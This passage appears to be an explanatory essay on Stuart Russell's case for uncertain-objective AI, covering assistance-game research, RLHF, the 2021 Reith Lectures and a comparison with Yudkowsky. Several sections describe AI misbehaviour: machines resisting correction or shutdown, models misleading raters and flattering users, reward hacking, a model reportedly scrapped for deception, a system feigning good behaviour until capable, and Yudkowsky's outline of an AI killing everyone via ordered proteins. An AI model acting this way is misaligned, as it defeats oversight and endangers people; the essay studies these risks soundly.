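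Russell knew of these difficulties, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite *Human Compatible* for several of them, including changing preferences, spiteful preferences and the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. They propose that instead of taking preferences as its basic target, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This is a sensible way to think about a chatbot or a medical adviser, and it copes better with disagreement than adding up everyone's preferences does. But it doesn't remove Russell's original problem, because people can't write down a complete standard for a good assistant any more than they can write down everything they want. Part of being a good assistant is also finding out what the person needs, so a machine that follows such standards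 would still have reason to be unsure that it had understood them.

### Assistance games at larger scale

For several years, researchers tried assistance games only on tiny problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals in a small two-dimensional grid. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), another Berkeley paper, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human builds a house from blocks, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

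An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, at first learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and most of its early blocks were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then built AssistanceZero, which adapts the method behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. One part predicts what the human will do next and which changes will earn points, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's moves. In tests with a simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from about 200 to 158, and the pair finished about 80 percent of the house instead of 71 percent. AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house itself, compared with about 7 percent for the best version of PPO.

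The assistant also helped real people, who used significantly fewer actions than when they built alone and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Once, after it had built the walls too high, the human broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is the kind of response to correction that Russell had hoped for, and nobody had programmed it directly. But in this game, success was already defined as a house that matched the plan, and the human knew the plan exactly. The assistant also had nothing to gain by resisting correction. The experiment shows that researchers can solve assistance games far larger than before. It doesn't test whether the assistant would stay open to correction if its model of human preferences were wrong.

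In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human who has limited reasoning ability and can send the machine messages about what she wants, though sending them sometimes lowers her utility. They confirmed that a machine trying to maximise her utility will leave the switch alone only if it is unsure what her utility is. They also extended the analysis to people who can't rank some of their options, a feature of human values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had stressed.

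*The Oversight Game* (2025) proposes another way to get a machine to defer to a human. The machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is the one-step special case where the human can only approve or shut it down. The machine's learned rewards give it an incentive to ask, without any built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. This may suit existing systems, which designers train with rewards. But safety then depends on getting those rewards right, and Russell introduced uncertainty because he doubted that people could do that.

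### How chatbot training compares

Developers of large language models have adopted only part of Russell's proposal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to those judgments and train the model to produce answers that the function scores highly. The developers learn what a good answer is from people's choices instead of writing down a definition, much as Russell's third principle recommends, and they usually assume Boltzmann rationality.

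RLHF differs from an assistance game in the next step, when developers treat the learned reward function as the objective and train the model to maximise it. This is still the standard model, with a better way of writing the objective. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it has two bad effects. The model can gain by misleading raters, because its score depends on what they think. It also has little reason to ask what the user meant or to admit doubt, because developers reward single answers. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her and can benefit from what it learns by asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace RLHF with assistance games in training language models, but they have not yet done so.

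Russell made the same criticism to ERR Novaator, saying that today's chatbots flatter their users instead of telling them the truth because they were trained to please. He proposed a system that is never fully certain of its objective and that, when in doubt, considers the interests of all humanity as well as the user's. He also took some of the blame for the standard model, admitting that when he wrote the first edition of the textbook, he hadn't noticed that people can't put everything that matters into one measure of performance.

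Language models have made one part of his programme easier. They learn a good deal about human values from their training text, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out. An assistance game needs a reasonable prior over what people might want, and a language model could supply a far better one than a programmer could write by hand. But it doesn't supply the deference to people that the programme also needs, as the reward hacking that METR reported in 2025 showed.

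### Russell's regret about the word "alignment"

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. It had come to suggest that the only solution was to build machines that match people perfectly, know exactly what people want and help them get it, a goal he called unattainable. He also thought it was a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to work on its own.

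The date fits his reply to Lanier on Edge.org, where he called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". His own research partly encouraged the reading he now rejects. The 2016 paper on assistance games presented them as a formal definition of the "value alignment problem", and those games have one correct θ for the robot to discover. *Human Compatible* described the machine as *initially* uncertain, which suggests that it would eventually become certain.

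Russell still stood by his remedy. A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would have no reason to defer to them, and one that wrongly believed it knew would be like the robot whose estimates run from 5 to 15. He always meant his proposal for machines that lack that knowledge. His emphasis has shifted from uncertainty as a starting point to uncertainty as a permanent condition. This answers the fear that a machine will become certain and stop listening, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, whose machine stops as soon as it expects the drawbacks of listening to outweigh the value of anything more it could learn.

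## The Reith Lectures: how the case was adapted for radio

In December 2021, the BBC broadcast four lectures by Russell under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, which gave him a much broader audience than *Human Compatible* had. He kept his argument about fixed objectives but cut much of the theory behind it. He also gave half the series to weapons and jobs, where the danger comes mostly from machines that do exactly what their owners want.

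### What an invitation from the BBC means

The BBC started the Reith Lectures in 1948 in honour of John Reith, its first director-general, who thought broadcasting should enrich the country's intellectual life. Nearly every year since then, it has invited a prominent person to give lectures on national radio about a subject of public interest. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, lectured in 1953, and Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, lectured in 2020.

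Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). Earlier lecturers had touched on his subject. Leon Bagrit, an industrialist whose company made computers, spoke on automation in 1964. In 1984 the philosopher John Searle used part of his series to argue that running a program could never be enough to give a computer a mind.

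An invitation to give the Reith Lectures lends the speaker a good deal of standing. Keith Scott wrote in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* (2022), a paper for a conference on cyber warfare, that the lectures set out the "approved version" of their topic. That is too strong if it means that the BBC vouches for the argument. Nobody referees the lectures, and the BBC has invited people with sharply opposed views. It cancelled the 1992 series because it "simply couldn't find anyone to do them". The invitation shows only that editors at a national broadcaster thought AI mattered and that Russell was a good person to explain it. But most listeners can't assess a computer scientist's work, so they probably took the choice as a recommendation.

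The hosts added to the impression of official approval. Russell gave the first lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. He gave the last at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, which a government research council and Newcastle University had set up with £15 million each to help businesses use data. *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), an announcement from UKRI, the public body that oversees the research councils, called the Newcastle lecture "fascinating" and described the country's strengths in AI. It mentioned human control over increasingly capable systems, but not catastrophe. These institutions exist to promote the technology, so their willingness to host its best-known internal critic is some evidence that they no longer found him embarrassing, but not that they agreed with him.

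### From first drafts to four programmes

In an interview published as BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, Russell told Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, that his first drafts were "much too pointy-headed" because they dwelt on the intellectual roots of AI and on how definitions of rationality had changed over the centuries. So he settled on an introductory lecture about the good and bad prospects, one about weapons, one about jobs, and a final one on how to keep control.

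*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), published a few months after the lectures in the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is a more academic version of the case. It starts with Aristotle on means and ends, then moves to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed averaging possible outcomes by their probabilities, and to the axioms with which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern tied preferences to utility in the 1940s. It then surveys AI methods since the 1950s. Weapons and lost jobs get only part of a sentence, in a list of present concerns that Russell leaves to the other contributors to concentrate on general-purpose AI. *Human Compatible* had covered both in one of its ten chapters.

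| Lecture | Place | Broadcast in 2021 | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Biggest Event in Human History | London | 1 December | Machines that pursue badly chosen objectives | Mostly left to the fourth lecture |
| The Future Role of AI in Warfare | Manchester | 8 December | Cheap weapons that choose human targets | A treaty banning them |
| AI in the Economy | Edinburgh | Presumably 15 December, between two other Wednesday broadcasts | Machines that do most paid work | Redistribution, and new kinds of work |
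| AI: A Future for Humans? | Newcastle | 22 December | Loss of control over very capable machines | Machines that are unsure of their objective |

Only the first and last lectures are mainly about AI risk in the sense of machines escaping human control. A drone that kills its intended target has the objective its owner wants, and so does a robot that replaces a warehouse worker. Making either machine unsure of its objective would do little to help the victim or the worker.

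Russell told BBC News that weapons deserved a whole lecture because the matter was urgent, since manufacturers were starting to make and sell the machines he had been warning about for six or seven years. Critics often complain that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. That complaint would be unfair to this series, which spent two weeks on drones and unemployment before returning to the control problem. But a listener who heard only the middle two lectures could have missed his main argument.

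Russell also simplified his vocabulary. Soon after the lectures, he told a World Economic Forum podcast that he had settled on "general purpose AI" partly because it sounds less threatening than "superintelligent AI". He explained the idea to BBC News with a simple, appealing and unthreatening example of a town that needs a new school. Software would discuss the design with the head teacher and get the permits, robot trucks and builders would arrive, and the school would be ready in a week.

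When Cellan-Jones asked whether he hoped people would come away scared, Russell said that "a little bit of fear" was appropriate. He wanted the kind of fear that people ought to have about the climate, enough to make them act before it is too late. He didn't want anyone to wake up thinking their laptop was going to murder them. But earlier in the interview he had said that the world was at a point of extreme danger, and the BBC promised in its headline to explain "why people should be scared".

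Russell's comparison with the climate works well as a point about timing, since in both cases good conditions today are no evidence about the next fifty years. But it also makes his case look stronger than it was. By 2021 climate scientists had a long record of measured warming and agreed almost unanimously about its cause. AI researchers had no such record of machines escaping control, and well-informed people such as LeCun and Mitchell still rejected his conclusion.

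### London: benefits first

BBC Radio 4's programme page, *The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021), lists the first lecture as airing at 9 a.m. on 1 December. The lecture's title came from the line on Russell's 2013 slides, but left out the part saying that the event might also be the last.

Russell began with achievements in AI. A short New Statesman review (2021) mentions Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat him and which he showed on television in 1956, and a Mercedes that drove itself on a German motorway in 1987. Russell then quoted Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1609 that the mechanical arts can serve "as well for the cure as for the hurt".

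Russell described a golden age in which everyone on Earth would have a respectable standard of living. In his essay, he calculated that if "respectable" means what an American at the 88th percentile has, world output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Discounted at 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05). He assumed only that general-purpose AI would let people use existing technology far more efficiently and on a larger scale, without any new inventions. He admitted that land and raw materials might become relatively more expensive and that companies or countries might hoard the gains.

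The estimate is very rough, but it makes it hard to see Russell as opposed to technology. It also explains why he thinks the field won't simply stop, since even a small chance of a gain that large would justify far more investment than AI was getting.

The harms included racial and gender bias, disinformation, faked videos and cybercrime, but Russell's main example was again social media. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that the algorithms behind people's feeds have more power over what they take in "than any dictator in human history", and that the algorithms had learned to change users' minds. He had told the Guardian much the same before the broadcasts. *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021), an interview dated 29 October, reports his view that a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than people at everything, and that with social media the danger was "unfolding now".

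Russell was more careful when an interviewer pressed him on the World Economic Forum podcast. Asked how such systems drive polarisation, he said that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves. He said the data that outsiders had analysed was suggestive but not conclusive, and that the claim that algorithms learn to manipulate people held "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". The passages that the New Statesman quoted include none of these reservations, and its reviewer added that "we've all witnessed the results". Other listeners could easily have taken the claim for an established fact too.

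*Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary of all four lectures by the World Socialist Movement, a small socialist organisation, includes a comparison that newspapers mostly ignored. Russell said that people have called corporations profit-maximising algorithms, but that it is silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". He had used the same idea in his 2019 argument with LeCun, with oil companies as the example. On the radio, it let him explain a misaligned machine to listeners who had never written code but had dealt with a large company.

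### Manchester: the case against autonomous weapons

Russell gave the second lecture, on lethal autonomous weapons, in the Whitworth Hall at the University of Manchester on 3 November. The United Nations, as quoted in Prospect, defines these as weapons that "locate, select and engage human targets without human supervision", where "engage" means kill. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had already called them morally repugnant and said that international law should prohibit them.

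Russell had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for years, most effectively with *Slaughterbots*, a short film he released with the Future of Life Institute in November 2017. It opens with an executive demonstrating a palm-sized drone that carries a small explosive charge and finds its victim by face recognition. The executive tells his audience that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the film only combines and shrinks technologies that already exist. The film drew more than two million views on YouTube, and its makers showed it to diplomats in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms.

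Russell says the Russian ambassador sneered that this was science fiction and nothing to worry about for 25 or 30 years. Russell answered that his colleagues in robotics could build such a weapon in a few months with a few graduate students. He told BBC News that about three weeks later the Turkish company STM announced the Kargu, which he called "basically a slightly larger version of the Slaughterbot".

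Russell told this story in the lecture too, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The drone in the film is about 8 centimetres across, whereas a Kargu weighs around seven kilograms. STM must also have been working on the Kargu long before anyone saw the film. At least one listener, the World Socialist Movement, missed this and described a Turkish firm as building its weapon "3 weeks later". Still, the ambassador was clearly wrong about the date. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 the year before, and described it as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether it had done so, or whether it had killed anybody.

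Russell's central argument was that autonomous drones could be used in far greater numbers than remotely controlled ones. Remotely controlled drones need operators, so a thousand simultaneous attacks take about a thousand people. If each drone finds its own target, one person can launch a thousand, or a million, for little more than the price of the hardware. Cheap drones could therefore become weapons of mass destruction that don't require uranium or a missile programme. Russell expected that, once mass-produced, they would reach everyone, including terrorists, and make wars easier to start and harder to contain.

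Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, had attacked the film in December 2017. He pointed out that armies were already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and said chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would not prevent terrorists from making crude weapons at home. Russell and three co-authors replied the following month that the danger lay in large numbers of drones and that an unregulated arms race would not make anyone safer.

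Scharre was right that defenders would adapt, though chicken wire protects buildings better than crowds outdoors. The two sides of the treaty debate were partly talking about different threats. A ban could do little about somebody who builds ten drones in a garage, but much more about a manufacturer that wants to sell a hundred thousand. Only the manufacturer's drones fit Russell's description of a weapon of mass destruction.

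According to the World Socialist Movement, he was optimistic about a ban in the lecture and cited earlier treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers. The laser ban is probably his best precedent, because governments agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons widely. His other examples have a mixed record. The United States, Russia and China never joined the land mine treaty, and Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons.

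Autonomous weapons also raise a verification problem that none of these treaties had to solve. Inspectors can look for nerve gas in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a human operator and a drone that doesn't may differ only in their software, which the owner can change in minutes. In the week after the broadcast, the convention's member countries met in Geneva and failed to agree to negotiate a ban. They decide by consensus, and several military powers, including Russia and the United States, held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

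### Scott's objection to the warfare lecture

Scott thought the warfare lecture interesting and well expressed, but he was troubled that the BBC had presented a campaigner as a neutral authority. Russell had narrated *Slaughterbots*, had worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and had no direct experience of working with the armed forces. Scott argued that by giving him the platform, the BBC made him "the de facto expert voice" and sidelined other views.

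Scott timed the programme to show how one-sided it was. Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 73.72 percent of the broadcast. Ten audience members spoke for between 15 seconds and 1 minute 42 seconds each. The chair, the journalist Anita Anand, presumably accounts for most of the rest. Scott argued that the questions gave "an impression of a free exchange of views" although Russell's position dominated throughout. He also asked how the BBC had chosen the audience and what it had cut.

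The 74 percent is weak evidence of bias, because a lecturer is supposed to do most of the talking and the BBC called the programme a lecture. Scott also doesn't discuss how the questioners' time was divided. By his timings, the ten questioners had about seven minutes between them, and nearly five of those went to three people from the defence world: an air commodore at the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. The BBC therefore gave most of the questioners' time to the people best placed to oppose Russell, but Scott doesn't set out what they argued, so his figures can't show whether Russell faced serious opposition.

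Scott's complaint about labelling is harder to dismiss. The BBC's guidelines, which he quotes, allow a speaker to argue from one point of view but require that audiences be able to tell when they are hearing a personal opinion. The lecture's title gave its subject as the future role of AI in warfare, but he thought the content amounted to "Why Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems are a Bad Thing". The advance publicity was even more open-ended. According to Prolific North's *BBC Reith Lectures on living alongside AI to come from Manchester and Newcastle*, the lecture would address whether AI would reduce harm to civilians or make weapons more lethal.

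Russell left out much that was relevant to that question. Scott listed uses of AI that armies were more likely to adopt soon, such as using driverless vehicles to supply troops, predicting when equipment will fail, and sorting large amounts of data from satellites and sensors. Most of what an army does is supply. In Iraq in 2005, only 11 percent of American troops were in combat roles. AI might also help commanders rehearse a battle many times before fighting it, which could shorten wars and save lives, a possibility that Scott says Russell never raised.

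The World Socialist Movement's summary is one of the few detailed records of what anyone heard, and it gives mixed evidence on whether listeners took Russell for a neutral expert. Its writer understood that Russell had made a frightening film and wanted autonomous weapons banned, so his campaigning was no secret by the end of the hour. But the writer also came away believing that "the entire AI industry" opposed such weapons, although some firms were developing them. This is roughly what Scott feared would happen, that a listener would know the speaker had a position but not realise that informed people held a different one.

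Scott, who had a position too, was writing for researchers in cyber warfare and told them that Russell's conclusions were contrary to many of their opinions. He claimed that Russell's stance would rule out research on defending against autonomous weapons, but a weapons ban need not do that. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, permits work on protection against chemical attack.

The Reith Lectures have always let one person argue a case, and they would be much less worth hearing without the opinions. The BBC could have met most of Scott's objection by having Anand say at the start that Russell was campaigning for a treaty and that the British government did not support one. Scott accepted that Russell might well be right about the danger. He was mostly disappointed with the BBC, which he thought should have held a debate.

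### Edinburgh: jobs

Russell gave the third lecture in Edinburgh, on technological unemployment, a phrase that the economist John Maynard Keynes made famous in 1930. Economists had long argued that machines create as many jobs as they destroy, because when a machine makes something cheaper, people have money left over to spend on other things, and somebody has to produce those.

Russell accepted that this happens but denied that it must always happen. According to the World Socialist Movement, he explained why with an analogy about paintbrushes, which also appears in *Human Compatible*. If the only brushes were a single hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years and nobody would employ house painters. As brushes get wider, painting becomes affordable and the trade grows. If a better brush halves the work in each house and triples the number of people who can afford it, the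 total amount of work rises by half. But once every house has fresh paint, another such improvement brings in few new customers and halves the number of painters. Technology therefore creates jobs in a trade up to a certain point and destroys them after it, so earlier job growth does not show that later improvements will also create jobs.

Displaced painters can find other work as long as there are trades that machines can't do. To show what would happen if machines could do every trade, Russell asked listeners of the World Economic Forum podcast to imagine that everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thought nobody would keep their job.

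The twin argument is sound about the end point, provided that employers don't care whether a person does the work, but it doesn't show how soon that point might come. On the podcast, Russell gave rough figures for possible job losses along the way. Three or four million people pick items off shelves in warehouses where robots already bring the shelves to them, so a robot with good enough hands could replace them without anyone redesigning the building. Self-driving taxis would threaten the jobs of some 25 million drivers.

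Russell disliked the usual answer, retraining everybody as data scientists, because the world doesn't need billions of them. He favored work in which being human is an advantage, such as care, teaching and companionship. People can draw on their own experience to understand how others feel. Anyone who has hit their thumb with a hammer knows how it feels when someone else does it, without needing a doctorate in neuroscience. He said people pay a surgeon a thousand times more than a babysitter because the surgeon knows how to fix a leg, while hardly anyone has worked out how to improve another person's life. He wanted research and education to spend the coming decades learning how to do that. In the lecture he said he knew of no near-term solution "other than redistribution".

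Prospect called the idea that AI would simply bring mass unemployment or total leisure "a historically illiterate mistake", arguing that factories, cars and computers had changed where people lived and what they wanted as well as who did which job. This is a fair warning against imagining new machines in an otherwise unchanged society. But it relies on the historical record, and the paintbrush analogy is meant to show that history may be a poor guide here.

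### Newcastle: the remedy in plain words

Russell waited until the last lecture to present his remedy, machines that are unsure of their objective. He introduced it through Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which many listeners would have known. The World Socialist Movement reports that the EU had asked him whether it could turn those laws into legislation, and that he had said they were illogical and unworkable. He gave one reason on the podcast. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, but no car can guarantee safety on a motorway, so a self-driving car that obeyed the law would never leave the garage.

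For radio, Russell replaced the mathematics of assistance games with stories. In the podcast version, a person sent to fetch coffee from an expensive Paris hotel would come back and ask whether you really wanted to pay 13 euros for it, and a machine that knows it doesn't know your preferences would do the same. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Fitton (2022), a retired family doctor, copied out passages of the lecture for an online health forum. Based on those passages, Russell seems to have told the audience how the idea came to him and how he wrote down his three principles over the next few days.

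The lectures dropped some of the caution along with the mathematics. According to Fitton, Russell said that machines that know they don't know the true objective "would solve the control problem". Fitton's account is not fully reliable, since it dates Turing's 1951 prediction to 1936, but if the wording is right, the claim is much bolder than anything in Russell's academic version. There, Russell wrote that the robot benefits people "under certain assumptions" about its starting beliefs, and he followed this with a long list of open problems. Yudkowsky and Carey had attacked those same assumptions, and a radio listener could not have known that the argument depended on them.

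Adrian Hilton, who runs an AI institute at the University of Surrey, responded on the morning of the broadcast in the university's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*. He asked for "more robust controls" than the three principles and wanted engineers to build in points at which a machine must stop and consult a person. Using Russell's example of machines that look after children, he said parents should limit how much responsibility such a machine has and oversee the values it teaches.

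Russell's machine would also stop and ask, but only because it works out that asking is useful. Hilton wanted a rule that holds whatever the machine works out. Carey's case for a separate shutdown mechanism made the same point more technically.

Russell ended by discussing his own profession. He said that AI researchers thought they were doing good work while ethicists scolded them. He wanted them to think as doctors do, for whom being a good doctor already means healing people, "not lining one's pockets by selling fake medicine". Being good at AI would then mean building systems that benefit people. Russell had argued to colleagues since 2014 that safety belongs inside the field, and here he made the same argument in terms that required no knowledge of AI.

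### What reviewers made of it

The press was mostly friendly. The New Statesman called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", although its review appeared in an issue dated the day of the first broadcast and described only that lecture in detail. The review opened with a joke about the extinction of the human race "by robot overlords", an image Russell had spent years trying to separate from his argument. He said on the podcast that machines becoming conscious and deciding they hate humans was "not really on the cards".

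Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) drew a moral lesson from the first lecture, which it discussed alongside a series about people who look for sperm donors online. It reversed Russell's definition of intelligence, suggesting that perhaps humans are stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve their objectives. It noted his assurance that machines behaving this way were not imminent, and said that social media already showed what single-minded pursuit of an objective can do. The review used the lecture intelligently but left out extinction.

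Prospect's writer, who sat in the London audience with Bostrom, gave the fullest response. The writer saw no particular reason to believe Hawking or Musk on the dangers of AI, because neither was an expert in it. Russell got a more careful hearing because he was an expert, and the writer found him "neither the over-optimistic Pollyanna nor the doomsaying Cassandra". But the writer still doubted that general intelligence was a clear enough idea to aim for, and asked why anyone would want a single machine that can build bridges, run elections and teach children to read.

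The BBC does not seem to have published audience figures for the lectures. It repeated the first one on a Friday evening in February 2022, and Radio 4 ran a companion series presented by Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry. The only comparable figure from the weeks when the lectures first aired is for the sequel to *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute put the film on YouTube the day before the London lecture was broadcast, and it had more than two million views eight days later, on the morning of the warfare broadcast.

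## How Russell's message differed from the rationalists'

Anyone who had followed Eliezer Yudkowsky would have recognised much of Russell's first and last Reith Lectures. Both men argue that a capable enough machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, even without malice or a survival instinct. Russell credited Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky for parts of this argument. But his explanation of how machines come to have wrong goals differed from Yudkowsky's, and he was far more hopeful about what people could do.

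Yudkowsky set out his position in four main texts over seventeen years. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, for academics. Yudkowsky (2006) began the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, and he began *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a later academic collection, with the same warning. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of some forty reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, written for readers who already knew the debate. *Time* published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in March 2023. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public.

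The table compares these texts with *Human Compatible*, the Reith Lectures and Russell's interviews from the same years as the book and the lectures.

| | Russell, 2019–2021 | Yudkowsky, later with Soares, 2008–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Engineers give machines fixed objectives, and could stop doing so | Nobody knows how to give a powerful mind any particular goal |
| Speed of the transition | The argument works at any speed, and early warnings are likely | Sudden gains are likely, and people must succeed at the first dangerous attempt |
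| Prospect of a fix | A new basis for AI, with some of the mathematics already done | Possible in principle, but far out of reach with current methods |
| Probability of doom | No figure; extinction is possible but not "particularly plausible" | Close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
| Present harms | Early cases of the same problem, above all on social media | Mostly beside the point |
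| Vocabulary and examples | King Midas, coffee, household robots, oil companies | Paperclips, smiley faces, nanotechnology, human evolution |
| Audience | The public, AI researchers and scholars in other fields | Academics and online followers at first, the general public from 2023 |

### A design mistake or an unsolved problem

*Human Compatible* attributes the danger to the convention of giving machines fixed objectives, which AI researchers learned from textbooks, including Russell's own. If that is the mistake, the field can correct it by changing what it tries to build.

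Yudkowsky thinks engineers can't yet reliably give a powerful system any goal, good or bad. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that training a system on an exact measure of success does not make it pursue that measure once its circumstances change. His evidence is human evolution, which selected our ancestors only for how many descendants they left. People came to want food, sex and company rather than descendants above everything, and when they became clever enough to invent contraception, many used it.

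Researchers call this the problem of *inner alignment*, which is whether a trained system ends up with the goal its makers trained it on. Midas's problem is usually called *outer alignment*, because he got exactly what he asked for and it was the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares made the point about inner alignment in their 2025 book by writing that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them.

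Yudkowsky admits that evolution is the only case he has in which this kind of process produced a general intelligence. Engineers, unlike evolution, can also examine a system, choose what it learns from and train it again. The comparison shows that training on the right goal can fail, but it is weak support for near certainty that it will.

Russell recognized the problem of machines that engineers cannot see into, but set it aside. A reader of the alignment newsletter written by Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, picked out the only paragraph on it in *Human Compatible*. Russell wrote there that the task was fortunately not to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. If it were, "we would be toast". He said such a machine might as well have come from outer space. He also ruled out copying a human brain or breeding programs by simulated evolution, since both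 guarantee that nobody will understand the result, but he did not mention deep learning there.

Both men thought that people could not control a powerful machine they didn't understand, but they disagreed about whether anyone would build one. Russell expected AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs first, which Shah lists as understanding language and common sense, building up knowledge over time, finding hierarchy in complex tasks, and deciding what to think about next. Shah suspected that learning alone might be enough, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were working on that assumption.

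In a comment below the newsletter, Shah described the kind of machine he thought the book assumed, though he made clear that the description was his own. It would plan and reason with explicit algorithms that engineers could read, and deep learning would only supply input, as the eyes do for the rest of the brain. Such a machine would have no inner alignment problem, so most of the work of aligning it would be giving it the right objective.

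Large language models turned out much closer to what Shah expected. Nobody wrote down their goals, and researchers can read only a little of what goes on inside them. By Russell's 2019 reasoning, this is the worse case, and his remedy doesn't directly apply to it, because engineers must be able to decide what a machine believes and wants before they can make it unsure about human preferences.

### Warnings, second chances and proof

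In 2008, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how slow AI research could still lead to a sudden jump in capability. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago spent weeks in 1942 stacking graphite and uranium, and little happened until the pile was large enough. Each generation of neutrons was then only about 0.06 percent larger than the one before, but the generations followed so quickly that the reaction doubled every two minutes. An AI that could improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

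*AGI Ruin* developed this into an argument about second chances. People can learn a great deal from weak systems whose failures do no lasting damage. But once a system can kill everyone, its builders have to get everything important right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", because one mistake is enough. Tests on weaker systems may not help much, because some problems appear only in stronger ones. For example, a system has no reason to deceive its programmers by behaving well until it is clever enough to see what it would gain.

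Russell's argument doesn't depend on AI improving quickly. In *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Russell was defending a much weaker claim than Bostrom had: if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become cleverer than people, and perhaps people should worry about that. This claim is hard to attack, and Alexander thought most attempts were bad. But it doesn't settle whether people will be able to correct their mistakes as they go along, and any plan for dealing with the danger depends on that.

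Russell was more hopeful than the rationalists, but he set a much higher standard for success. A reader commenting on Shah's newsletter quoted the kind of theorem Russell hoped researchers would prove. It would start from a description of a machine's parts, how they connect and how each one learns, and show that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior is almost as good for people as the best that any machine of the same power could do. The result would have to hold however clever the parts became. Russell said the field was a long way from proving this for any really intelligent machine in the real world. He also warned that a proof from false assumptions describes an imaginary world. For example, engineers can treat a steel beam as rigid only after checking that the real one will hardly bend.

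Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did one enormous and useful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require proof, or an AI that shared human values exactly. He thought even this standard was far beyond current methods, though possible to meet in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in six months.

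Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky relied on a calculated probability of doom. Russell gave no figure in these years and needed none, because he argued that the danger was real enough to justify work on it. Yudkowsky wrote as though extinction were the obvious result. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and they are less sure that somebody will build the machine than that it would kill everyone. Their certainty about the consequence makes the message clear, but a reader who thinks any step in the argument is merely likely has to reject the title.

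### Coffee, nanotechnology and social media

The two men also chose different examples. Many stories in *Human Compatible* feature a robot butler called Robbie and his owner Harriet, who mostly wants her shopping done or her appointments booked. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture builds machines the size of bacteria, which spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everybody at the same moment. He offered this as a minimum, since an AI cleverer than people would presumably find a better plan.

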